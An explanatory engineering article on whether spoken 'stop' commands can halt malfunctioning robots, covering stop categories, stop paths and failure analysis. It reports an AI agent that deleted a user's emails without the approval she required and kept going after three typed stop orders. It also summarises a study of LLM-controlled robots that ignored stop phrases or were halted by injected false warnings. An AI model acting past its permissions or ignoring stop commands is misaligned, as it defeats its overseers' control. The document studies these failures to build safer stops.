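# Spoken stop commands as a safety mechanism for a malfunctioning robot

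## What it takes to stop a robot

A spoken stop is a word or phrase, such as "stop", that a robot is designed to recognise and obey by halting. People usually use it when the robot is already malfunctioning, meaning that it moves or acts in a way its users did not intend, whether the cause is hardware, software, communication or learned behaviour. For example, the nearest person may shout when a household robot keeps pushing against an occupied chair, or when an arm swings its load the wrong way. The command works only if the microphones, the speech recognition, the software that acts on it and the motor control all still work, and one of these may be what has failed.

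A person can shout "stop" with both arms full or one arm trapped. A shout carries across a room, so it can be used even when a button on the robot's body is out of reach or on the far side of the moving part, and nobody has to learn how to do it. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward, 2020), a report on a 2019 US National Science Foundation workshop, gives similar reasons for using speech in general: it is potentially the fastest way to exchange information with a robot, it lets one operator direct a team of robots without a handheld controller, and it suits people who are busy with something else or who are not experts. The paper also predicts that people will treat speech as the main way of dealing with robots as the machines grow more capable. If that is right, people will shout "stop" whether or not anyone has built the robot to respond.

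The case for spoken stop commands is stronger in homes than in factories. *Robotics* (2025), the current safety standard for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), assumes workplaces that are closed to the public and admit only working adults. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), which covers personal care robots, has to allow for users of any age or capability. It also distinguishes the operator, whose job includes stopping the robot, from the user, who may simply be the person the robot helps and may never have read the manual.

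### The layers of a robot

ISO defines a robot as a powered mechanism that is programmable in two or more axes, has some autonomy, and moves within its environment to perform tasks. Several layers of equipment produce that movement, and some can stop it much more directly than others.

The most basic way to stop a robot is to cut its power. Most industrial robots run on electricity, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), though compressed air often works the gripper. Cutting the power stops the motors from pushing, but the robot still has its momentum and any energy stored in springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders. An arm that needs power to hold itself up may also fall. OSHA warns that this can happen when hydraulic arms lose pressure, and considers electric robots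 safer and quicker to stop in an emergency.

Motor drives are the electronic units that feed current to a robot's motors. Many have a safe-torque-off function, which removes the energy that produces torque. A change at the drive's own safety input triggers this function without involving the robot's main computer or motion software.

The motion controller is a computer that sends commands to the drives. Many times a second, it works out how each joint should move to follow the intended path and corrects for errors using readings from encoders, the sensors that measure how far each joint has turned. It can stop the robot gently by lowering the commanded speed to zero and then holding position, but only while its program is running and its encoder readings are accurate.

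Planning software decides what the robot should do next, such as fetch a cup, go to the kitchen or wait. In some recent robots, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, does part of this planning. The planning software does not control the motors directly, so it can stop the robot only by cancelling a goal or sending a new instruction to the motion controller. If the instruction never arrives, the robot continues what it was doing.

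Sensors supply all of this with information. OSHA's list of sensors for industrial robots includes cameras, touch switches, range finders and encoders, but no microphones. Marge and colleagues, writing about robots that converse, count headset microphones and microphone arrays as sensors. No sensor stops a robot by itself; its effect depends on where its signal goes. A light curtain (a row of beams across an opening) can feed a safety circuit that acts on the drives. A microphone normally feeds the speech software, which passes its result to the planning software, so a shout enters the robot about as far from the motors as a signal can.

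### Ordinary, protective and emergency stops

An ordinary stop is part of normal use. A person or program tells the robot to pause or finish, the motion controller brings it to rest, and the next command can start it again. The 2025 industrial standard calls this a "normal stop" and gives it its own clause, alongside those on emergency and protective stops. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that it is meant for occasions such as the end of a shift, should not make the robot drop its load, and should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The new rules make it a safety function on industrial robots, but a "pause" in a household robot's phone app can be implemented entirely in ordinary software.

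A protective stop is a halt that the robot's safety system makes to prevent harm. ISO describes it as an interruption that allows "an orderly cessation of motion for safeguarding purposes". Usually a sensor triggers it, as when a laser scanner detects a leg inside a zone around the robot or someone walks through a light curtain. The *Safety FAQ* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of arms that work beside people, calls this kind of halt a "safeguard stop". The drives keep their power, the safety system checks that the robot stays still, and work can resume automatically or after a manual reset, depending on the set-up. Universal Robots' *protective_stop()* documents a command that lets a program trigger a protective stop, and notes that it is not for simply pausing. Speech software could in principle use this command, but a program that had crashed could not send it.

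An emergency stop is a function that a person starts with one action to end or avert a dangerous situation. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires the function to be available at all times and to override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of trapped people. Once active, the stop must stay in force until someone resets it by hand. Until then, no start command may have any effect on the stopped operations, and the reset itself must not set the machine moving. A person deciding to use the device should not have to think about what will follow, so the designer must choose beforehand how hard to brake and which equipment must keep running, such as a magnetic chuck that grips a workpiece. ISO also treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards and forbids its use as a substitute for them,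 since it does nothing until a person has noticed the danger and acted.

These stops differ most clearly in what happens to the power. Electrical standards for machinery define three stop categories, which Universal Robots uses as follows.

| Stop category | How the arm comes to rest | Drive power | Use on Universal Robots' arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled | Goes off immediately | Some faults and breaches of safety limits |
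| 1 | Controlled braking | Goes off once the arm has stopped | Emergency stop |
| 2 | Controlled braking, then the arm holds its position | Stays on | Safeguard stop |

Other makers define these stops differently. In Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, the emergency stop leads either to safe torque off, which amounts to category 0, or to a controlled stop followed by loss of torque, depending on how the installer has configured the arm. The protective stop can do either of these or stop the arm and keep the power on. A bystander can therefore tell from a stop's name who or what starts it and how binding it is, but not necessarily how the arm will behave once it is triggered.

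An emergency stop device is most often a button. The switch maker IDEC quotes ISO's rule that the part a person operates must be red. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, also lists wires, ropes, bars, handles and uncovered foot pedals, all of which people push, pull or step on.

"Kill switch" and "big red button" are looser terms than "emergency stop". A kill switch is any device that shuts a machine down immediately when nobody can shut it down in the usual way, and it is commonly a big red button. Many people use both names for an emergency stop. This is mostly harmless, but a kill switch may wreck the equipment to stop it quickly, whereas ISO expects an emergency stop to end dangerous movement without creating new hazards. "Kill switch" can also mean software that disables a phone or a program remotely, which requires a working connection and working software at the other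 end.

By these definitions, a spoken stop built in the usual way is an ordinary stop, however urgently someone shouts it. Its signal goes through the normal software and has only the priority the programmers gave it.

### How a sound becomes a command

Speech recognition begins with a microphone, which turns changes in air pressure into a stream of numbers. Software cuts the stream into short slices, measures the energy in each slice at different frequencies, and passes the result to a model that has learned from many recordings which patterns go with which words. Full transcription produces text, which does not move the robot by itself. In the design that Marge and colleagues describe, a language component therefore converts the words into a meaning and an intention, dialogue software checks whether the robot has understood (and may have it ask the speaker to repeat), and planning software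 turns the intention into a goal and the goal into movements. A keyword spotter is a far smaller program that detects only a few fixed words. It continuously computes a score for each word and sends a signal when the score for "stop" passes a threshold. It can be small enough to run on a cheap chip inside the robot, but it does not interpret anything, so "don't stop" or a line from a film on television may set it off. Designers choose the threshold, and raising it reduces false stops, where the robot halts though nobody asked it to, but increases misses, where someone gives the command and the robot does not stop.

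Some features of full transcription suit conversation but can delay an emergency stop. The system may ask the speaker to repeat an unclear order. Many recognisers have also been built to wait until the speaker has finished, and some send the sound to a distant server. Marge and colleagues judged in 2020 that such cloud services were too slow for many robots. Speech systems have improved a great deal since then, but a robot that needs a server to recognise "stop" still can't do so if its network connection fails.

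### A healthy robot and a faulty one

Whether a spoken command stops a healthy robot is a separate question from whether it stops a robot in which something has already failed. People who test robots can easily answer one and believe they have answered both.

Even a robot with no faults can have serious trouble hearing a stop command and stopping in time. Background noise, distance, accents and the whine of the robot's own motors make speech harder to recognize, and the robot takes time to come to rest. Marge and colleagues observe that success in demonstrations is a poor predictor of success in deployment, because most demonstrations show an ideal case. Their concern, however, is with open and unpredictable surroundings rather than malfunctions. A noisy kitchen can make a command harder to recognize even when every part of the robot works.

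A robot that halts every time a tester shouts "stop" may still fail to halt when it malfunctions. Suppose it passes a thousand trials over a month in different rooms, always with the microphone connected, the main computer running and the motion controller taking commands. Then the main computer freezes while the drives continue at the last speed they received. If the speech recogniser runs on that same computer, the thousand successes don't show whether the next shout will work, because the tester never tried the command in that condition. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault disables both the robot's normal behaviour and the means of stopping it. How far the test results mislead depends on how often the two fail together, which can be calculated.

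Some faults don't affect the parts of the robot that carry out a spoken stop command. If the camera software mistakes a glass door for open space, the robot will drive at the door, but its microphone, speech recogniser and motion controller will still work, so "stop" should work about as well as it did in the trials. The answer to the second question therefore depends on the kind of fault, and an overall success rate hides the differences.

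Designers of emergency stops have to consider from the start whether the stop will work when the robot itself is malfunctioning. ISO counts among emergencies those caused by a malfunction or failure of any part of the machine, and requires the stop to be operational at all times. Universal Robots meets this requirement with two independent safety channels that monitor each other, so that a single fault cannot disable the safety function, and an outside certifier has checked the design. Fail-safe wiring guards against a broken wire by allowing motion only while a continuous signal is present. A spoken command that passes through the robot's ordinary software has no comparable assurance until someone has examined the possible faults and determined which of them leave the path from microphone to motors intact.

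## List the malfunctions in which someone will need to stop the robot

The designer should write a list of faults before choosing any means of stopping the robot. A designer who has already settled on a voice command will tend to think of faults it can handle, such as the robot fetching the wrong cup, and overlook faults that would disable it, such as a frozen computer.

### How to write the list

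The designer can start with the movements that could hurt someone or break something, such as pushing without stopping, falling, swinging an arm, driving towards a staircase or failing to release a grip. For each movement, the designer checks what could fail in each of the robot's layers (power, drives, motion controller, planning software and sensors) to cause it. If an arm keeps pressing on someone's chest, for example, the drive may have stopped responding to commands, a touch sensor may be stuck at zero, the computer may have frozen, or the planning software may have classified the person as a cushion. The person under the arm can't tell these causes apart, but a spoken stop command may work for some and not for others, so each row of the list should name a cause.

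The list should also include cases where nothing has broken, such as a robot correctly carrying out an order that someone gave by accident. It should include a dead microphone too, which doesn't make the robot move but can go unnoticed for months, until another fault makes someone shout a stop command.

Published research can help designers find gaps in the list. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found research on hardware failures, falls, secure communication and the reliability of AI control. A list that omits one of these areas is probably incomplete. Most of the studies concern physical safety and fewer deal with software and communications, so a designer who relies only on the literature may list too few software and communication faults.

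For each fault, the designer then asks whether a usable sound signal still reaches the software, whether the software still recognises the word, and whether the resulting command still reaches the motors and changes what they do. If any answer is no, the spoken command will not stop the robot.

The table below lists the answers to these questions, one fault at a time, for a common design. The microphone is on the robot's body, the speech recogniser runs on its main computer, and a recognised "stop" goes through the planning software to the motion controller. The answers are inferred from how these layers connect, not from tests, and a robot with different wiring would need its own table.

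| Fault | What people may see | Hearing | Recognition | Command delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or overloaded computer | The last movement continues, or the robot moves in jerks | The microphone works, but the computer may not read it | Fails if frozen; late or unreliable if overloaded | Fails if frozen; late if overloaded |
| Lost network or remote control | The robot continues its last order, halts or falls | Survives | Survives on the robot; fails if a distant server does the work | Survives from the robot's own microphone; fails from a phone or remote |
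| Failed microphone | Nothing, until someone shouts | Fails | Has no signal to work on | Survives, but no command arrives |
| Sensor error | The robot drives at a glass door or grips too hard | Survives | Survives | Usually survives; a bad encoder reading can spoil the braking |
| Unstable balance control | Staggering, thrashing or a fall | Survives, with more noise | Less reliable in the noise | The command arrives at the controller that is failing |
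| Runaway motor drive | One joint or wheel moves regardless of orders | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Misunderstood task | Smooth, competent movement towards the wrong result | Survives | Usually survives | Uncertain if the software that misunderstood the task must also process "stop" |
| Learned behaviour with a wrong aim | Smooth movement that serves some unintended goal | Survives | Usually survives | Uncertain if the learned program decides how to respond |

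### Faults that spare the command and faults that disable it

In some of these faults, the robot does the wrong thing but can still hear and obey commands. A sensor error, such as failing to detect the glass door, is the clearest example. Many misunderstood tasks are similar, particularly if the program that listens for "stop" is separate from the one that interpreted the task. A spoken stop is useful in these cases, which are probably the ones most people imagine when they ask for a stop command.

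Other faults both make the robot dangerous and disable the spoken command. If the computer freezes, every step in processing the command can fail at once. Overload is harder to notice because the robot may still respond, but too late. Suppose the recogniser takes 1.5 seconds to process each second of sound and works through the recording in order. If a person shouts "stop" ten seconds after the overload begins, the recogniser won't reach the word for another five seconds. Software that discards sound to keep up avoids this delay but may discard the command.

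When a motor drive runs away, a spoken stop command has no effect, even if the speech system is working correctly. The robot can recognise "stop", send the right command and reply "stopping" while the joint keeps turning, because the speech software produces the reply without measuring the joint. A tester who counts spoken replies as successful stops would record this failure as a success.

The effect of a lost connection depends on what the link carried. If it sent speech to a server for recognition, the robot can no longer recognise the command. If it carried orders from an operator's remote control, the robot can still hear, but the operator has lost the usual means of stopping it and is more likely to shout. The designer must also decide what the robot does when the orders cease, because a robot that keeps going needs someone to stop it, while one that halts by itself may not.

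When balance control malfunctions, stopping is difficult because a two-legged robot has to keep making small corrections just to stand still. Obeying "stop" therefore depends on the same controller that has become unstable. Sometimes no command could arrive in time. *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* (Ngo, 2026) describes a humanoid called Iron, from the Chinese car maker Xpeng, which lost its balance as it lifted an arm on a stage in Shenzhen on 31 January. Staff rushed forward, but it fell on its face. This was a fall rather than a failure to stop, but it belongs in the table because cutting the motors would not have kept the robot upright.

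Whether a spoken "stop" works on a robot with learned behaviour depends on where the command enters the system. If the command is an input to the program that learned the behaviour, training determines how the program responds. If the command bypasses that program and acts on the motion controller or the drives, the program's goal matters much less, though it could still affect whether the robot moves away from the person or blocks access to a button.

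### The robot on the floor in Beijing

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot dropped to the floor at a stand and rolled about while staff tried without success to calm it. A report by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), traces this widely shared case to a visitor's video shown by the Chinese portal Cnwest. The Indian broadcaster NDTV describes the robot thrashing its arms and legs on its back while several engineers tried to restrain it and "appeared to struggle to immediately power it down".

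The evidence that the robot had lost its remote link is weaker. RIA Novosti does not mention a remote. NDTV says that the connection "reportedly" failed, and reproduces a post on X with the same qualified claim. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* also says "reportedly", while the Italian agency Adnkronos states the failure as a fact without giving a source. None of these reports names the robot's maker or quotes the maker or the organisers, so they may agree only because the outlets repeated one another.

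The footage is good evidence that a humanoid lay thrashing and people tried to hold it down. It does not establish why the robot fell, whether it had an emergency stop, whether anyone pressed one, or how long it took to shut it down. None of the four reports mentions a spoken command or says whether the robot could have responded to one.

Two explanations would fit the video. The remote link may have failed while the robot continued its last movement, in which case a spoken stop handled on the robot itself might have worked. If the remote was also the only way to stop the robot, losing that one radio link would have disabled both control and stopping, a common-cause failure that didn't involve speech. Alternatively, the remote may have been working, but the balance controller kept making corrections meant for a standing robot after the robot had fallen. In that case, a spoken stop would have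 gone to the malfunctioning controller.

Adnkronos also describes a second robot at the event, which gained too much speed in a running trial and could neither stop nor turn. It hit a barrier and fell backwards with sparks coming from its waist. The cause could be a sensor error, a control error or something else, and the agency does not say whether anyone tried to stop the robot. *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes both the crash and the thrashing to "technical failures". An AI system wrote that summary, so it is not independent confirmation of either case.

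### Service robots in crowded places

A better-documented case, reported in March 2026, involves a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a customer's video of the robot dancing too close to a table. One employee tried to pull it away but couldn't. Two more joined in, and the robot kept marching in place while all three held it. Staff eventually deactivated it.

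The people responsible for the robot gave ordinary explanations for the video, which looks like a machine out of control. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* (Ngo, 2026) reports that a restaurant employee told The Mercury News someone had accidentally activated a more vigorous dance mode. ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) repeats the employees' account from the same newspaper, so it is not a second source. Haidilao later said that the robot was in "celebration mode" in a tight space, and was close to the diners because a customer had asked for that, according to TechCentral.ie's opinion piece *The robot didn't go rogue*. The company has an interest in an innocent explanation, but both accounts could be true, since an employee could have chosen the wrong dance while the robot was too close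 to the diners.

If so, every part of the robot may have been working when three people could not hold it still. A spoken stop should have worked if the robot had a microphone, could pick out the word in a busy restaurant and accepted commands in the middle of a dance. The last condition is easy to overlook because a programmer may reasonably write a dance as a fixed sequence that runs to its end. The robot would then not act on "stop" until the dance was over.

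Staff may have had another way to stop the robot that was too slow. TechCentral.ie points out that one employee in the video seems to be using a phone, perhaps to stop the robot through an app, and leaves open whether the robot also had an emergency stop. Even a reliable app can take too long if someone has to unlock a phone and find the right screen while the robot is scattering crockery.

Two other incidents involve contact with the public but are weaker evidence of failed stops. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a humanoid performing at a sports meet at Xi'an Eurasia University pulled a student into an unplanned hug, and staff had to pull it away. Their use of their hands suggests, but does not prove, that they had no quicker means within reach. *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*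 (OECD, 2025) reports that an H1 humanoid, made by the Chinese company Unitree, went at a spectator who had held out a hand at a festival in Tianjin. The entry, also written by AI, attributes this to "a programming or sensor error" and does not say that anyone tried and failed to stop the robot. Those two causes would go in different rows of the table, and only an engineer with access to the robot's records could tell which one occurred.

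### A software agent that went on deleting email

The clearest record of someone giving stop commands to a misbehaving system involves OpenClaw, which is not a robot but an open-source AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer for its user. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to, but it began deleting emails anyway.

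Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes her screenshot, which shows when she sent each message. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she typed "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one meant to discard everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer it was running on. She later told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host", in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

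Yue's account is first-hand and the screenshot supports it, but it is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says, again in an AI-generated summary, that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which has a human editor and draws on one Business Insider article, says only that the agent "attempted" to delete them. The number does not affect the point about stopping.

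She attributed the failure to compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of a long conversation to fit the amount of text its language model can handle. The instructions had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened record no longer included the instruction to wait for approval.

This explains why the agent began to act without permission, but not why three further messages telling it to stop had no effect. The agent may have held new messages in a queue until it finished its current run of commands, or the language model may have received them and carried on with the task. The screenshot doesn't show which happened. In a robot, the corresponding faults would be a "stop" that waits until the current movement ends and a "stop" that reaches the planning software but doesn't change the plan.

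This case is useful for judging spoken stops because the commands were typed, which ruled out problems with noise, accent or distance from a microphone. Three clear commands still failed, so better speech recognition would not have helped. Yue stopped the agent by ending the program from outside, which did not require the agent to process any message, although she had to reach the computer first. The case is also why the table's row on misunderstood tasks contains the word "uncertain". If the same program interprets the task and handles "stop", both functions can fail together even when no component has broken.

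### What case reports cannot show

Each of these cases shows that a certain failure can happen, which is reason enough to add a row to the list, but the cases don't show how often the failures happen. Five reported failures to stop a robot in a year would be alarming if people had tried 20 times (a 25% failure rate) and much less so if they had tried 100,000 times (0.005%). Nobody publishes the number of attempts, because successful stops aren't newsworthy.

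Press attention also affects which failures become known. News outlets around the world can use a video of a humanoid thrashing in front of a crowd, but a cleaning robot that ignores its owner in the kitchen usually gets no coverage. Databases that draw on the same press do not correct for this. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor collects and classifies its incidents automatically from news sources, so a rise in its entries may reflect more robots, more failures or more press interest.

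Some reports contain too little detail to check. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) describes a viral video in which a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicks the remote out of an engineer's hand. The article names neither the engineer nor the place, and says only that the robot "seemed to have a malfunction". A robot that disables its own remote control by moving would be an important addition to the list, but the designer can include that possibility by considering where the operator stands, without treating the video as proof.

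The maker of a robot can collect the details that press reports omit. It would need to record every attempt to stop the robot, successful or not, along with how the person tried to stop it, the time until the motors stopped, any fault engineers found afterwards, and the total hours of operation. Spoken attempts need particular care because a log of recognised commands omits those the robot failed to recognise. To find them, the maker has to ask the people who were there or keep a separate sound recording, which in a private home requires their consent.

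## Trace the spoken word to the motors and find what it shares with the fault

Once the designer has the list of faults, they can draw the stop path, which is every part that must work for a shout to stop the motors. If a part on that path is also on the list, one failure could both start the dangerous movement and disable the command that should end it.

### From the microphone to the brakes

Suppose a household robot is pressing a tray into someone's ribs and the person shouts "stop". The sound first has to reach a working microphone. A loose connector, a blocked opening or an update that leaves the input muted will keep the robot from hearing the word, and the software may not raise an alarm, because a dead microphone's stream of zeros looks much like a very quiet room. A shout from a few centimetres away can also overload a healthy microphone and distort the word.

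To isolate speech, noise-removal software then subtracts whatever the robot's own loudspeaker is playing and suppresses steady sounds such as fans and motors. Engineers normally tune it on a robot that is working properly. A motor straining against a person, or a limb banging on the floor, makes louder and less regular noise, and the software may leave that noise in or remove part of the word with it. A fault can therefore garble the command even when the audio system is working.

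Next, a speech detector picks out the stretches of sound that contain a voice, so that the recogniser does not have to process silence. The detector has to accept a single shouted syllable, which lasts well under a second and can resemble a slammed door. It also has to be active when the person shouts, but some robots listen only after a wake phrase, such as the robot's name, and some stop listening while they talk or carry out the previous command.

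The recogniser turns the selected sound into a word. It needs processor time, memory and an intact copy of its model or, if it runs on a remote server, a network connection and a valid account.

Some program must then interpret the word, since "stop" could mean stop moving, stop talking or stop the music. A keyword program avoids the problem by treating every "stop" as an order to halt. A language model works out the meaning each time from the conversation, the task and its instructions, so it can misread the command for the same reason it misread the task.

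The resulting command travels as a message from one program to another. For the command to work, the receiving program must be running, accept a halt in whatever mode the robot is in, and handle the message ahead of any others that are waiting. In many robot systems, a program gets no error when it sends messages to a channel that no other program reads, which can happen, for instance, after an update renames the channel.

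Finally, the motion controller has to slow the joints. It needs accurate encoder readings, drives that follow its commands, and brakes strong enough for the arm and its load.

If each of these seven steps worked 99 times in 100 and failed independently of the others, the whole path would work about 93 times in 100. Better parts would improve that figure, but they would not solve the larger problem that several steps can fail together. Five of them, from noise removal to sending the message, normally run on the robot's main computer, along with much of the software that moves the robot. If that computer freezes, all five stop working at once.

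### When a language model decides whether to stop

Three designs differ in how much of this path they share with the rest of the robot. The one that shares the most sends the spoken word to the same language model that chooses the robot's actions. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface of this kind for Obi, a commercial feeding robot whose light arm scoops food from four bowls. Obi normally comes with two buttons, and the researchers wanted to let people with motor impairments ask for food in their own words.

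The user says "Hey Obi", waits for a beep and speaks. OpenAI's Whisper service transcribes the speech. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo receives the text along with a description of the robot and writes a short program, which the robot runs. The model can use one function, obi.stop(), to permanently end whatever code is running, and another to pause the code until the user asks for it to resume.

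A spoken stop on this robot depends on the wake-phrase detector, the internet connection, two remote services and the model's choice of the right function. If someone shouts "stop" without first saying "Hey Obi", the system does not process the command. At a demonstration of an earlier version, visitors had to wait a few seconds after a command for the robot to move, and some repeated themselves because they could not tell whether it had heard them. In the later study, some participants spoke before the beep and the system missed their first few words, which would mean missing a one-word command entirely.

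Padmanabha and colleagues tested the final version with 11 people aged 72 to 91, and six said it did not carry out commands reliably. The five set tasks all concerned eating, such as taking a large scoop or scraping a bowl, so the results do not include a success rate for stopping. A designer who copied the system would also need to check whether ending the program stops a movement it has already sent to the arm.

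None of this makes Obi dangerous. Its arm is light, its spoon comes off in a collision, and the language model can only select from fixed movements at limited speeds. The researchers listed the stop function under user control, as something that helps people feel in charge, and listed safety separately. A designer who relied on the same function for safety on a heavier robot would need much more from it.

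A faster model and a better microphone would remove some of these weaknesses, but the robot would still stop only if the model selected that action. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) examines the opposite risk, that strangers could halt robots by playing false warnings near them. Its experiments gave the models short safety phrases as error-free text, so they also show how often a model fails to stop when speech recognition is not the cause.

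The study simulated a household robot and ran it with four vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. At each decision, the model received a picture of a room, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, the conversation so far, and a line of text labelled as sound from the microphone. It then chose one of 25 actions, including stopping. The most permissive prompt told the models to treat audio as trustworthy. With that prompt and the five most effective phrases, the models made a hard stop in 45.0% (InternVL), 70.4% (GPT-5-Nano), 71.0% (Gemini) and 84.0% (Qwen) of trials. Even under these favourable conditions, 16% to 55% of clear warnings did not produce a hard stop, depending on the model.

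The single word "stop" did much worse, producing a hard stop in 10.4% of trials across all models and prompts. That figure understates how often an ordinary robot would stop, because six of the seven prompts were defences meant to make the models more cautious about such phrases.

One of those defences was an instruction to treat all audio as unreliable. It reduced hard stops to between 1.7% and 30%, but the models also responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen usually acknowledged the phrase without stopping. In one response it wrote "I acknowledge the audio alert about stopping" and said it would continue with the operator's instructions. Steinberg and Gal count such replies as disruption because the robot loses time, but for a person under the robot's arm, the stop command has failed.

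These percentages should not be applied directly to a robot in a kitchen. The tests used no physical robot and presented the phrases as ambient sound, often from an unknown speaker. A model might well give more weight to a command from its owner. The pictures showed ordinary household scenes, which gave the models less reason to stop than a view of the robot's arm across someone's chest would. Newer models may also respond differently.

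The experiment shows that a model of this kind weighs a stop phrase against all its other input, and that changing the prompt can completely alter the outcome. A maker who rewrites the prompt to fix an unrelated behavior could change how the robot responds to "stop" without changing the speech system, and so should repeat the stopping tests after each rewrite. The OpenClaw agent, which kept issuing commands after three typed orders to stop, may have shown the same weakness outside the laboratory. Steinberg and Gal recommend that safety decisions not rest on the language model alone, though they did not test any alternative.

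### Taking the word past the language model

A second design checks for the word "stop" before the text reaches the language model. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a Universal Robots arm at Chulalongkorn University that works this way. Language models plan the arm's tasks, but they receive an ordinary instruction only when the speaker ends it with "execute". The speech program sends "stop" without waiting for "execute", over a high-priority channel that bypasses the planning software and halts the arm.

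This removes the language model from the stop path, so neither the prompt nor a misunderstood task can affect the response. The speech program still has to send its audio to AssemblyAI, a commercial transcription service, and keep checking for the result. It then passes the word on through ROS2, a widely used system for exchanging messages between robot programs. A dead microphone, a failed transcription request or a frozen computer would each prevent the halt. A keyword spotter on the robot could replace the transcription service and any network connection it needs, but the stop would still depend on the computer.

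Sangchai and colleagues call the function an emergency stop, but it does not meet ISO's definition. The arm resumes when the user says "okay", without the manual reset that ISO requires. People may well say "okay" to calm each other down when a robot has just frightened them.

In a third design, a keyword spotter runs on its own processor with its own microphone, and its output goes straight to the robot's safety circuit. When the spotter detects "stop", it opens a contact, and the drives' safe-torque-off function removes the torque. This path still works if the main computer freezes. It also stops a runaway drive if the drive's safe-torque-off section still works. With fail-safe wiring, the robot stops if the spotter crashes or loses power, instead of continuing to run without a voice stop or any warning that it has failed.

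The table compares what the three designs need. Its entries follow from how the parts connect, not from tests.

| Part of the stop path | Language model decides | Keyword on the main computer | Separate spotter on the safety circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shout that is audible above the noise | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Microphone | Needed, usually shared | Needed, usually shared | Needed, but separate |
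| Network | Needed if the model or recogniser is remote | Needed if the recogniser is remote | Not needed |
| Language model | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Main computer | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Motion controller | Needed | Usually needed | Not needed to remove torque, but needed for controlled braking |
| Motor drives | Must obey normal commands | Must obey normal commands | Only the safe-torque-off section must work |
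| Brakes and joints | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The last column is an improvement only if the spotter is truly separate from the main computer. A maker might save a few cents by feeding the spotter from the main computer's microphone, or might have the main computer load the spotter's settings each time the robot starts. Either choice would reintroduce a shared part that a simple diagram does not show. Two recognisers can also share a weakness without sharing hardware, since both may miss a screaming child if engineers trained both on recordings of calm adults.

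Noise remains a problem in all three designs because the malfunction can cause it. A robot thrashing on a hard floor makes the word harder for every nearby microphone to pick up. Separate electronics do not help with this, although a microphone mounted away from the robot might.

### The chance of a miss once something has failed

A safety calculation requires the probability that a spoken stop command fails when the robot is already malfunctioning. A 98% success rate in trials on a healthy robot isn't enough to find that probability. The designer also needs to know what share of malfunctions leave the whole voice path intact.

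These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Out of 100 malfunctions, 40 leave the voice path intact and 60 disable it. When the path is intact, the command works 98% of the time, as it does on a healthy robot. The robot also has a stop button that works in every malfunction, but the person reaches it only 90% of the time.

The spoken command alone stops the robot in 0.40 × 0.98, or about 39%, of malfunctions, and the button alone stops it in 90%. If the person tries both, the robot keeps going only when both fail. The command fails in 60.8% of malfunctions and the button in 10%. Assuming the chance of reaching the button doesn't depend on whether the voice path works, both fail in 0.608 × 0.10, or about 6.1%, of malfunctions, so together they stop the robot in about 93.9%.

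Suppose the designer had used the 98% from the healthy robot, assuming that a malfunction doesn't affect the voice command. The calculated chance that both would fail would be 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%, which gives a success rate of 99.8%. Over 1,000 malfunctions, the designer would expect two in which nothing stopped the robot. There would be 61, about thirty times the estimate, even though the two success rates look fairly close.

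In this example, adding a separate spotter for the stop command helps far more than improving the speech recogniser. If the recogniser never missed a word, the voice alone would stop the robot in 40% of malfunctions instead of 39%. If a separate spotter raised the share of malfunctions that leave the path intact from 40% to 80%, with the same 98% recognition, the voice alone would stop the robot in 78% of malfunctions, and voice and button together would stop it in 97.8%.

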